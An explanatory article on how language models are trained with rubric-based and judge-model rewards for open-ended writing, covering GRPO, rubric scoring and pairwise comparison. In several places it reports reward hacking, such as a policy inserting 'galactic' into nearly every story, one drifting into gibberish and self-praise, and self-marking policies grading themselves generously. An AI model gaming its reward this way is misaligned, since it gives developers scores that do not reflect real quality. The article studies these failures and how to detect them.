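# Rubric and judge-model rewards for training AI on writing that cannot be checked automatically

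## Rewards for writing that no program can check

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Developers first train it on a large amount of existing writing, then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this adjustment is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*.

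A program can calculate the reward for a sum or a piece of software, but not for a story or a philosophical essay. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used a second language model, the *judge*, to score such writing. Researchers disagree about whether a judge's scores reflect the quality of an argument or only its appearance.

### The training loop

One round of reinforcement learning has four steps.

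1. The software takes a prompt from a training set, say a competition problem in mathematics.
2. The policy writes several responses. It draws each word at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ.
3. A reward function gives each response a number.
4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's internal weights a little, so that responses with better numbers become more probable and the others less so.

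Then the software moves on to the next prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), ran this loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions at each step and 16 responses to each question, or more than five million responses. The training signal is a number, with no corrected solution or comments, so the developers can teach the policy about good work only through that number.

Mathematics and code suit the loop because a program can compute the reward. DeepSeek's software looked for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known one. For programming tasks, it ran the model's code against test cases. With these rewards, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had already named the method reinforcement learning with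 verifiable rewards. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes. The reward needs little processing, comes out the same every time, and does not depend on how the answer is phrased.

A program that compares final answers ignores the steps that led to them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that a model can reach a correct answer by flawed reasoning. In mathematics, developers can often accept this because they mostly want the right answer.

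The prompt "Do human beings have free will?" has no answer key. A good essay may defend compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if every event has a prior cause, or it may attack it. A program could count the words or check that "determinism" appears, but a worthless essay could pass both checks. A reader wants to know whether the steps of the argument are sound, and matching the final answer doesn't check the steps even in mathematics.

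*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a *conceptual question* as one where people have no realistic access to a true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, yet can make progress by weighing arguments. Questions about ethics, consciousness and free will are conceptual. The Riemann conjecture is not, however hard it is, and neither is the question of whether a certain chemical causes cancer. Some subjects contain both kinds of question. For example, whether a set of axioms for voting is consistent is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one.

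### From preference models to model judges

Reinforcement learning on open-ended writing is older than verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the earlier method, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* to many such choices and use its score as the reward. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one score is higher by 1, that response has a chance of about 73%.

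A reward model trained on human preferences can be used for any subject on which people have preferences. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (Wolfe) explains that the model also learns incidental patterns in the preference data, such as favoring longer answers or certain formatting. A policy trained against it for a long time tends to exploit these patterns. Raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure is called *reward hacking*, or gaming. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write stories until almost every one contained the word "galactic", while the reward kept rising. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training for *DeepSeek-R1*. It also names writing as a task for which a dependable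 reward is hard to build.

Researchers need a second measure that the policy does not train against to detect when the policy is gaming its reward. Baldo and colleagues use an outside benchmark, and treat a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward as the sign of hacking. A stronger judge or panel of judges used as the second measure is called a *gold judge*. It can reveal a bad reward only if its own verdicts are sound, and whether they are sound for philosophy is disputed.

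After 2024, verifiable rewards became the standard for mathematics and code, and they sustained much longer training than preference models had. Training on writing lagged behind, and developers turned to prompting a capable general-purpose model to grade responses directly, often with task-specific instructions. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes the evaluator, which is the judge model, from the standard, which is the *rubric*. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted and specific to one prompt, that the judge checks one by one or as a whole. A rubric for the free-will essay might ask whether the writer explains what would count as a free choice and whether the essay answers the most obvious objection to its own view.

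A judge model may score a single text or, as a *pairwise judge*, pick the better of two. In either case, developers may give it a *reference answer*, an example of a good text to compare with. A *critique model* describes a text's faults, as a step towards a score or as feedback. Developers can combine these methods, for instance by giving a pairwise judge a rubric and asking it for criticisms before it chooses.

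### GRPO and the size of a difference

Between the judge's score and the change in the policy stands an algorithm, and the algorithm affects what the score means. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second model about as large as the policy to predict what reward to expect. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each response then has an *advantage*:

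advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero. Other terms in the algorithm limit how far a single update can move the policy and penalise drift from an earlier copy of it.

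Suppose the policy writes four essays on free will and the judge gives them 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. The mean is 0.65, so three essays lie 0.05 below it and one lies 0.15 above. The average of the squared gaps is 0.0075, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.087. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation gives an advantage of −0.58 for each of the three lower-scoring essays and +1.73 for the best.

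If the best essay scores 0.62 instead, the gaps and the standard deviation both shrink to a tenth of their former size, so dividing the gaps by the standard deviation gives the same values as before.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the three equal essays | Advantage of the best essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.650 | 0.087 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.605 | 0.0087 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

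In general, one response that stands above a group of equals gets an advantage equal to the square root of the group size minus one, whatever the gap: 1.73 in a group of four, 3.87 in a group of sixteen. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which turns the figures in the table into −0.5 and +1.5. They are still the same in both rows.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with different reward ranges on one scale. This does little harm with right-or-wrong rewards, because two rewards can differ only if one answer is correct and the other is not. But a difference of 0.02 between a judge's scores may be only noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes judges that give the same content different scores when only its presentation changes. It explains that in GRPO, once the error is about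 as large as the true gap, a response that deserves a negative advantage can receive a positive one. If a judge's score for the same essay varies by 0.02 between readings, the essay that scored 0.62 may be the worst of the four, and training still pushes the policy just as strongly towards it.

How much this matters in practice is less clear than the arithmetic. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended prompts against a preference reward model, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. It made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. GPT-4o judged the writing results, so they show that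 another model chose the responses more often.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found the same effect in a film recommender. When they averaged the reward over everyone who had answered a request, a film suggested by one person in forty could earn the same advantage as a film suggested by all forty. One training run became unstable, but training was stable once they also controlled the length of the lists, and they treat the problem as a worst case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. Its tests on opinion survey questions showed no clear change with two responses and a slightly worse result with four.

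Some developers leave out the division, as Baldo and colleagues do. The essay that scored 0.62 then has an advantage of +0.015 and the essay that scored 0.80 has +0.15, so the first affects training one tenth as strongly. The judge's errors still affect training, but only in proportion to their size.

### Persuasive, true and well argued

A judge that gives one free-will essay 0.80 and another 0.60 might be responding to how *persuasive* they are, meaning how far they would move a reader, which depends on the reader as much as on the text. It might instead be responding to whether the conclusion is *true*, or whether it matches the one the judge would have reached. A developer who cares about philosophy wants the score to measure *argumentative quality*, which is how well a text's reasons support its conclusion or refute its target, regardless of style or whether the reader agrees with the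 conclusion.

Cooper and colleagues collected short position texts with critiques and had people experienced in such arguments rate each critique from 0 to 1. One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, from which it follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". Another is that the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, because accepting that premise means accepting, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

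Both critiques conclude that the position fails, so their conclusions are either both right or both wrong. But the three raters gave the critique of the belief premise 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the critique of the truth premise between 0.95 and 1.00. The first critique fails because the belief premise only reports an aunt's opinion, and anyone can accept that she holds it while thinking that Bertie should stay single. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave this critique 0.9 and praised it for spotting a hidden "ought". This was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, so it does not indicate the model's usual accuracy. Training on a mistaken reward like this would reinforce short, clear objections that resemble a familiar philosophical move but do not work.

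Two essays can also argue equally well for opposite conclusions. If one argues for free will and the other against it, at most one is right, but the problem of free will is unsolved. A judge that scored the essays on whether their conclusions were correct would therefore reward agreement with its own opinion.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose grading arguments rather than conclusions. They claim that people find arguments easier to rate, above all when they can see what the argument replies to. For example, utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that brings about the most welfare, runs into trouble when quantities of welfare can be infinite. This objection is sensible to raise with someone who has not considered it and nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases. A reader can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Cooper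 and colleagues admit that a theoretical justification is hard to give. Their evidence is that opponents in philosophical debates often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. A doubter could reply that people who agree an argument is important may still disagree about whether it succeeds, which is what a reward has to measure.

Supporters of rubrics think a judge is more reliable when it checks explicit criteria than when it gives an overall impression. Supporters of pairwise judging think it is easier to tell which of two texts is better than to score either one. Some want the judge to write out a text's faults first, so that its score rests on reasons people can inspect. Others propose training the judge on experts' ratings of arguments, such as those Cooper and colleagues collected for their LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation)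 dataset. Sceptics doubt that any current judge model can tell a sound philosophical argument from a good imitation, and would not train a policy on its verdicts.

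## The case for rubrics

A judge that gives an essay a single mark has to decide what matters in that kind of essay, how much each thing matters, and whether the essay does it. Supporters of rubrics want people or a stronger model to make the first two decisions in advance, so that the judge only has to check one criterion at a time. A judge can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an essay answers the most obvious objection to its own view, without being able to write the essay. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) base their method in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* on this difference between checking and writing. They first write criteria that a model can check, then look for prompts that suit them.

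Rubrics also give partial credit. If every response sampled for a hard prompt is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score and the policy learns nothing from them. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley argue that weighted criteria solve this, because training can favour a response that meets five of eight criteria over one that meets three.

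Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of 1. On this view, grading an essay differs from grading a sum only in needing more criteria. This works if the combined score on those criteria measures quality. Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as independent, meaning that a judge can check each one without the others. Medical answers come close to this, since an answer either gives the right dose or doesn't. Arguments fit less well, because one bad inference can ruin an essay that does everything else right.

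### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, trained a model on questions in medicine and science. Before training starts, a stronger model writes a rubric for each question. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for medicine and its o3-mini for science. The stronger model receives the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The finished rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, in four categories:

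- Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks. The instructions treat a response that misses one as invalid.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover helpful style and extra depth.
- Pitfall criteria cover mistakes and omissions that are common for this question.

The model that writes the rubric also gives each criterion a number. For explicit scoring, however, Gunjal and colleagues replace these numbers with one weight per category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

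The rubric then stays fixed. During training the policy writes 16 responses to each question, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, marks them in one of two ways. In *explicit aggregation* the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the software calculates

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives a single score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1.

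One question in the medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. Correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150.

Suppose the policy writes two answers. The *cautious answer* is two sentences long. It calculates the full deficit as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 and recommends about 150 over the first four hours. The *full-dose answer* is longer. It goes through the patient's weight and blood values, notes that his base deficit means severe acidosis, which needs careful treatment, applies the formula, and prescribes all 780 with no warning.

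| Criterion (shortened) | Category | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
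| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Reward | | | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The better answer wins, and the table shows why. But the full-dose answer fails an Essential criterion and could harm the patient, and it still gets more than a third of the marks because a weighted sum cannot make a single failure decisive.

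Another problem is that a judge could score the last criterion backwards. Gunjal and colleagues say in a footnote that they phrase pitfalls positively, as something the response avoids, so that a good response earns the weight. The table follows that rule. But their instructions to the rubric-writing model require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the criterion in the dataset describes a response that does *not* mention the risks when it gives the full amount. A judge that takes this wording literally would decide that the full-dose answer meets the criterion and the cautious answer doesn't. The rewards would then be 0.51 for the cautious answer and 0.55 for the full-dose answer, so training would push the policy towards the dangerous one. It is uncertain how often GPT-4o-mini read pitfalls this way. A judge that sees the whole rubric at once can more easily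 work out what a pitfall is for.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, and Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, instead subtract points for faults and divide by the total of the positive points only. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an explanation of reinforcement learning earns 3 points for a clear step-by-step structure and 6 for covering the key elements, and loses 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. A response that does all three gets (3 + 6 − 7) ÷ 9, or 0.22. An empty page would get 0 under this formula, whereas the other formula would give it 0.17 on the bicarbonate question for avoiding the pitfall.

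Huang and colleagues add a *veto*, which cancels the credit from all other criteria when a response fails a critical one. They also let the credit for each criterion level off, so that a policy gains little by doing one thing to excess. A veto suits philosophy better than a plain sum because, if the judge notices that an essay's central inference is broken, good structure and fair summaries can't make up for it.

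### What the medical and science results show

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 prompts in each field. They compared rubric rewards with a *direct Likert* reward, for which the same judge gives an overall mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The version in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats this result.

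The HealthBench gain is less trustworthy than the GPQA-Diamond gain. GPT-4o-mini graded HealthBench both in training and in the final test, so part of that gain may reflect its grading biases. GPQA-Diamond has right answers, so a judge's biases matter far less there, and the gain is smaller.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a further experiment that separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it.

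| Reward | Score on the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. Much of the gain from a rubric based on a reference therefore comes from the reference's content, which has both benefits and drawbacks if good answers can differ from the reference.

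Specific criteria matter more than the weights. A rubric of four general criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and helpful) did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what each question required. The score fell from 37.2% to 34.9% when only the Essential criteria were kept, rose to 38.8% without the category labels, and stayed the same without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls did not help because the model writing the rubric finds it hard to predict the policy's mistakes. The pitfalls' confused wording may be another reason.

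Implicit aggregation did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle. This is slightly awkward for the theory that rubrics help by sparing the judge from weighing criteria against each other, because in the best variant the judge still does that weighing.

They also tested whether rubrics make a judge more accurate. They took about 3,000 answers that doctors had approved and had a model make a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding an outdated fact. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and small judges gained most. The test favours rubrics, though, because a checklist is well suited to catching a missing warning. It may not catch an essay that changes the meaning of "free" in its third premise, since the essay can still include everything on the list.

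The closest the training data comes to philosophy is 377 questions on medical ethics, 1.9% of the medical set. Still, a rubric might have helped with Bertie and Aunt Dahlia. If one criterion had required the critique to locate the hidden "ought" in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, the critique that Claude Opus 4 overrated would have failed it. But whoever writes that criterion must already have found the flaw in the argument. A doctor or a textbook can supply the answer to a medical question, but there may be no comparable source for a conceptual one.

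### Checklists and self-marking

Ranasinghe and colleagues also worked on science, using about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They give the judge source material that they withhold from the policy. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) argues that a single reward discards the structure of a rubric. Its method groups the criteria by the ability they test and trains the weak abilities more. On science questions, it improved on the starting model by up to 7.43.

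*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests rubrics on instruction following, where many criteria are plain facts about the text. The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests. A model that turns a request straight into a checklist may only repeat the request in pieces. The checklists were better when models of different sizes first wrote good and bad responses, and a model then listed the ways a response could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge model scores each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the software averages the scores. If a program can check an item, such as whether a keyword appears, its result also counts.

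The researchers used the checklist scores to pick the better of two responses, then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than in a reinforcement learning loop like the one in *DeepSeek-R1*. The policy improved on all five benchmarks. When the judge gave an overall score without a checklist, the policy got worse on most of them. On AlpacaEval, for example, its win rate rose from 33.5% to 36.2% with checklists and fell to 28.8% without them. This is good evidence that the checklist helps, because the judge was the same in both cases. The results only partly support the paper's title, though. A policy trained with a strong reward model reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval and did slightly better than the checklist-trained policy on another general benchmark, but it did worse than the untrained policy on FollowBench, a test of detailed instructions.

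*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on instruction following, with 402 prompts and criteria curated by experts. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though this gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers used the same validation prompts to choose the best version of the model. Responses also became a third shorter, which shows that a rubric reward need not make answers longer.

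In medicine the opposite happened. Ye and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, removed the separate judge and let the policy mark its own answers against the HealthBench criteria. The danger is that the policy learns to mark itself generously. Before any training, Qwen3-32B already gave its own answers to a hard part of HealthBench an average of 0.288, while GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, gave them 0.147. Ye and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1 for the final test, where the self-marking policy scored 0.500, against 0.446 for a policy trained on marks from an unchanging copy of Qwen3-32B. The self-marking policy's agreement with doctors about which criteria an answer met did not decline. But its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and became less concise and harder to read. Doctors had written the criteria, which probably kept the self-marking reliable, and Ye and colleagues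 found that criteria written by a model worked less well. They tested the method only on medicine.

### Rubrics for writing

A policy can learn only from responses it produces, and a weak policy may never produce a good one. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the rubric in the policy's prompt and remove it as training proceeds. In each group of eight responses, one is written with all the criteria in the prompt, one with none, and the rest with shares in between. In the best setting, the criteria disappear almost completely about a fifth of the way through training. Each training update treats every response as an answer to the prompt without the rubric, so the policy learns to meet the criteria without being given them.

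They trained and tested the method on medicine, instruction following and writing. They tested writing with WritingBench, which covers literature and practical genres such as academic, legal and advertising texts, and with Creative Writing v3. Rubrics helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unevenly.

| Training | HealthBench-500 | WritingBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 45.2 | 37.4 |
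| Rubric rewards | 52.0 | 53.7 | 38.8 |
| Rubric rewards, rubric shown then withdrawn | 56.4 | 56.1 | 38.6 |
| Imitation of GPT-4.1's texts | 38.3 | 62.8 | 45.3 |
| Imitation, then rubric rewards | 55.5 | 66.7 | 43.6 |

In medicine, rubric rewards more than doubled the score. In creative writing they added about one point, while imitating GPT-4.1 added eight. Adding rubric rewards after the imitation improved practical writing further but made creative writing slightly worse. A stronger starting model, Qwen3-30B, gained 14 points on HealthBench-500, one on WritingBench and nothing on creative writing. Rubrics probably help more in medicine because a medical answer improves by including more of the right content, which is easy to list, while a story can meet every criterion and still be dull. Philosophical essays probably fall somewhere between medical answers and stories.

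Huang and colleagues, also at Ant Group, are more optimistic about writing. They built a bank of over 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on just over 5,000 examples. Training on strict instructions and creative tasks together lowered overall performance, so they trained on instructions first and then on open-ended tasks. They also added a rubric to penalise tricks the model had learned in early runs. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Creative Writing v3 rose from 77.8 to 81.9 and WritingBench from 75.7 to 80.1, while the score on one instruction-following test fell by about two points.

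Scores like these are hard to compare across papers. Zhou and colleagues tested the same released model and measured 66.4 on Creative Writing v3, about 15 points lower.

Huang and colleagues publish one of their rubrics, for a style they call "plain narrative". Its criteria include calm acceptance of fate, restrained emotion, short sentences and concrete details, and it explicitly ranks authentic style above technical correctness. They asked the trained model when it had felt most alive, and its response began with the title "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and an alpine wind that stops whispering. Some readers will find this less plain than the style the rubric describes. The rubric is also about style, so a policy could satisfy it perfectly without giving a reason for anything.

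In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) think that a criterion such as "argument quality" is too vague to be a reward until it specifies what the judge should find in the text. For each writing request, the model Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 candidate criteria and merges them into 5 to 8, so that no quality counts twice. It then describes several levels of success for each criterion. For argument quality, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the writer explains the connection. The reward is the total score divided by the highest possible total, so a criterion with a longer scale carries more weight.

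These levels describe features of a good argument, and a judge that applied them correctly would measure how good an argument is. But the hard part is deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the rubric leaves that to the judge.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues give the policy a rubric with every request, both during and after training. Once training ends, a small extra model writes a new rubric for each user's request. The 4-billion-parameter version's WritingBench score rose from 0.681 to 0.863. Qwen3-32B, which had written the smaller model's rubrics and example texts and graded its work, scored 0.788.

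Part of this gain may come from the training resembling the test. WritingBench also scores each text against criteria written for that request, so a model that has just read a similar list has an advantage. The gain also combines the effects of imitation, reinforcement learning and having the rubric while writing. Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement held across different evaluators, and their studies included four model judges and four human experts.

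Developers have also used rubrics to train large general-purpose models. Ye and colleagues mention the "self-critique rubric reward" of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. This reward uses only a small set of criteria, which the judge applies by comparing responses in pairs. Kimi K2 has the highest score of the general-purpose models, 0.859, in Zhao and colleagues' WritingBench table, though many other parts of its training could explain that.

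## The case for comparing two texts

The judge behind Kimi K2's rubric reward compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one alone. Supporters of pairwise judging think that both people and models compare texts more reliably than they score them. A reader choosing between two essays on free will only has to see which one does better, while a reader marking them out of 10 needs a stable sense of what separates a 7 from an 8 and has to apply it the same way to every essay. Research on training models for creative writing, such as *UniCreative* (2026), adds that preferences between two answers to one prompt vary less with the prompt's difficulty than scores do.

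Supporters also object that scores bunch together. Once a policy is competent, most of its essays meet most of the criteria, and a judge may give all of them between 8 and 9. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories using scores from a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained one did not consistently improve. When scores are close together, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify noise. Leaving out the division doesn't solve the problem, because the advantages then shrink towards zero and the policy stops learning.

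GRPO already subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, so if a judge is harsh about every essay on free will, the harshness cancels out. Comparison therefore helps less with difficult prompts than with the judge's inconsistency between readings, since a judge that reads two essays together can apply one standard to both. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Researchers train one policy on scores and another on comparisons, then check which one writes better.

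### From verdicts to rewards

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each text, so the software has to convert the judge's choices into numbers. In a *round robin*, the judge compares every pair of texts in the group, and each text's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Suppose the policy writes four essays on free will, A to D, which make six pairs. Judges often favour a text because it comes first or because it comes second, so the judge reads each pair in both orders and gives 12 verdicts.

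| Essay | Wins against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total wins | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The judge compared essays A and C twice, once in each order. Each essay won once, so the judge chose the essay in the same position both times. Counting both results scores the pair as a tie, so this bias doesn't decide the winner.

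The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models to human choices, can also turn these verdicts into scores. It gives each text a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is

strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

The software finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Here they are about 3.65 for A, 1 for B and C, and 0.27 for D, so the model predicts that A would beat B 78% of the time and D 93% of the time. In the version used for reward models, a text's score is the logarithm of its strength. In a full round robin, the strengths always rank the texts in the same order as their win counts, so the model is more useful when texts have faced different opponents.

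A single verdict doesn't show how much better the winner is. Many readings of the same pair would show this under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a text that scores 0.1 higher than another wins about 52% of the time. But training usually allows only one or two readings of each pair. If B, C and D are equally good and the judge guesses once for each pair, then three times out of four they will get 2, 1 and 0 wins against each other, and training will favour one of them even though it is no better. Comparison therefore avoids bunched scores partly by separating texts that should have the same score.

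The average reward in a round robin is also always one half, so four terrible essays earn as much on average as four excellent ones. Motwani and colleagues see this as a strength, because the policy can't push the average reward up while its writing gets worse. But developers can't tell from the reward whether the writing is improving, so they need a gold judge or human readers.

### The cost of extra judge calls

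Comparing every pair of texts in a group of G takes G × (G − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, so doubling the group roughly quadruples that number.

| Texts in the group | Scoring each text | Comparing with one baseline | Round robin | Round robin, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 | 240 |

Judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of verdicts again. Motwani and colleagues compare every pair of eight stories on up to 13 criteria, which takes 364 verdicts for one prompt by the end of training. For larger groups, they suggest a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs texts with similar records in each round. Four rounds with 16 texts would take 32 comparisons.

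Comparing every text with one *baseline* text takes about as little compute as scoring each text, but the result depends on the baseline. In the example, if D is the baseline, B wins both its comparisons and C wins one, so B looks better. If A is the baseline, B wins neither and C wins one, so C looks better.

### A weaker judge and a better policy

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training models at the Chinese company Alibaba, mainly on writing in Chinese, by comparing responses with a baseline. The judge is a *pairwise generative reward model*. It reads two responses, writes criteria that suit them and a critique, then scores each from 0 to 10. The training algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), picks one response at random from the group as the baseline. A response gets +1 if it scores higher than the baseline and −1 otherwise, and the algorithm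 uses this number directly as the advantage.

Because the baseline comes from the current policy, it improves as the policy does. But if the baseline is unusually good or bad, nearly every response gets the same reward. The software therefore skips prompts with lopsided results. In a group of 16, it keeps a split of 12 to 4 and drops a split of 13 to 3.

The judge started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Jia and colleagues trained it on examples of good judgements, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to score the preferred text in each pair higher. It picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of test pairs of cultural and creative writing, compared with 64.7% for a reward model that scores one text at a time. The reward model had far more training data, and Jia and colleagues had to stop training the pairwise judge early because the process had become too slow.

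The less accurate judge still produced the better policy on the paper's own test set, raising scores from 1.23 to 3.84, compared with 2.83 for the single-text reward model. The policy trained on single scores began to write gibberish, and its responses were about 45% longer and had seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Even so, this policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest in the comparison. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may not predict how well it works as a reward, because training pushes the policy toward texts that the judge overrates.

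It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from comparing texts. The two runs used different training algorithms and different judges. The test scores came from another single-text reward model, which Jia and colleagues had trained on preferences about the test prompts. They also asked people to compare two policies trained from a stronger starting model. On 166 prompts, people preferred the policy trained on comparisons 28 times and the one trained on single scores 18 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. People saw no clear difference on the other 120.

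### Rubrics for a pair of texts

A pairwise judge can also use a rubric. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes a new rubric for each pair. It first lists how the two texts differ in content, then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a general guide to good criteria. It compares the texts on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and the software takes the weighted average of these scores. A program checks anything it can, such as word count.

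Suppose essay A answers the objection that nobody chooses freely if earlier causes fix every choice, while essay C ignores the objection but defines its terms more clearly. The judge might give "answers the main objection" a weight of 3 and a verdict of +2 for A. It might give "defines its terms" a weight of 1 and a verdict of −1 for A. A's result against C is then the weighted average, (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 1.25.

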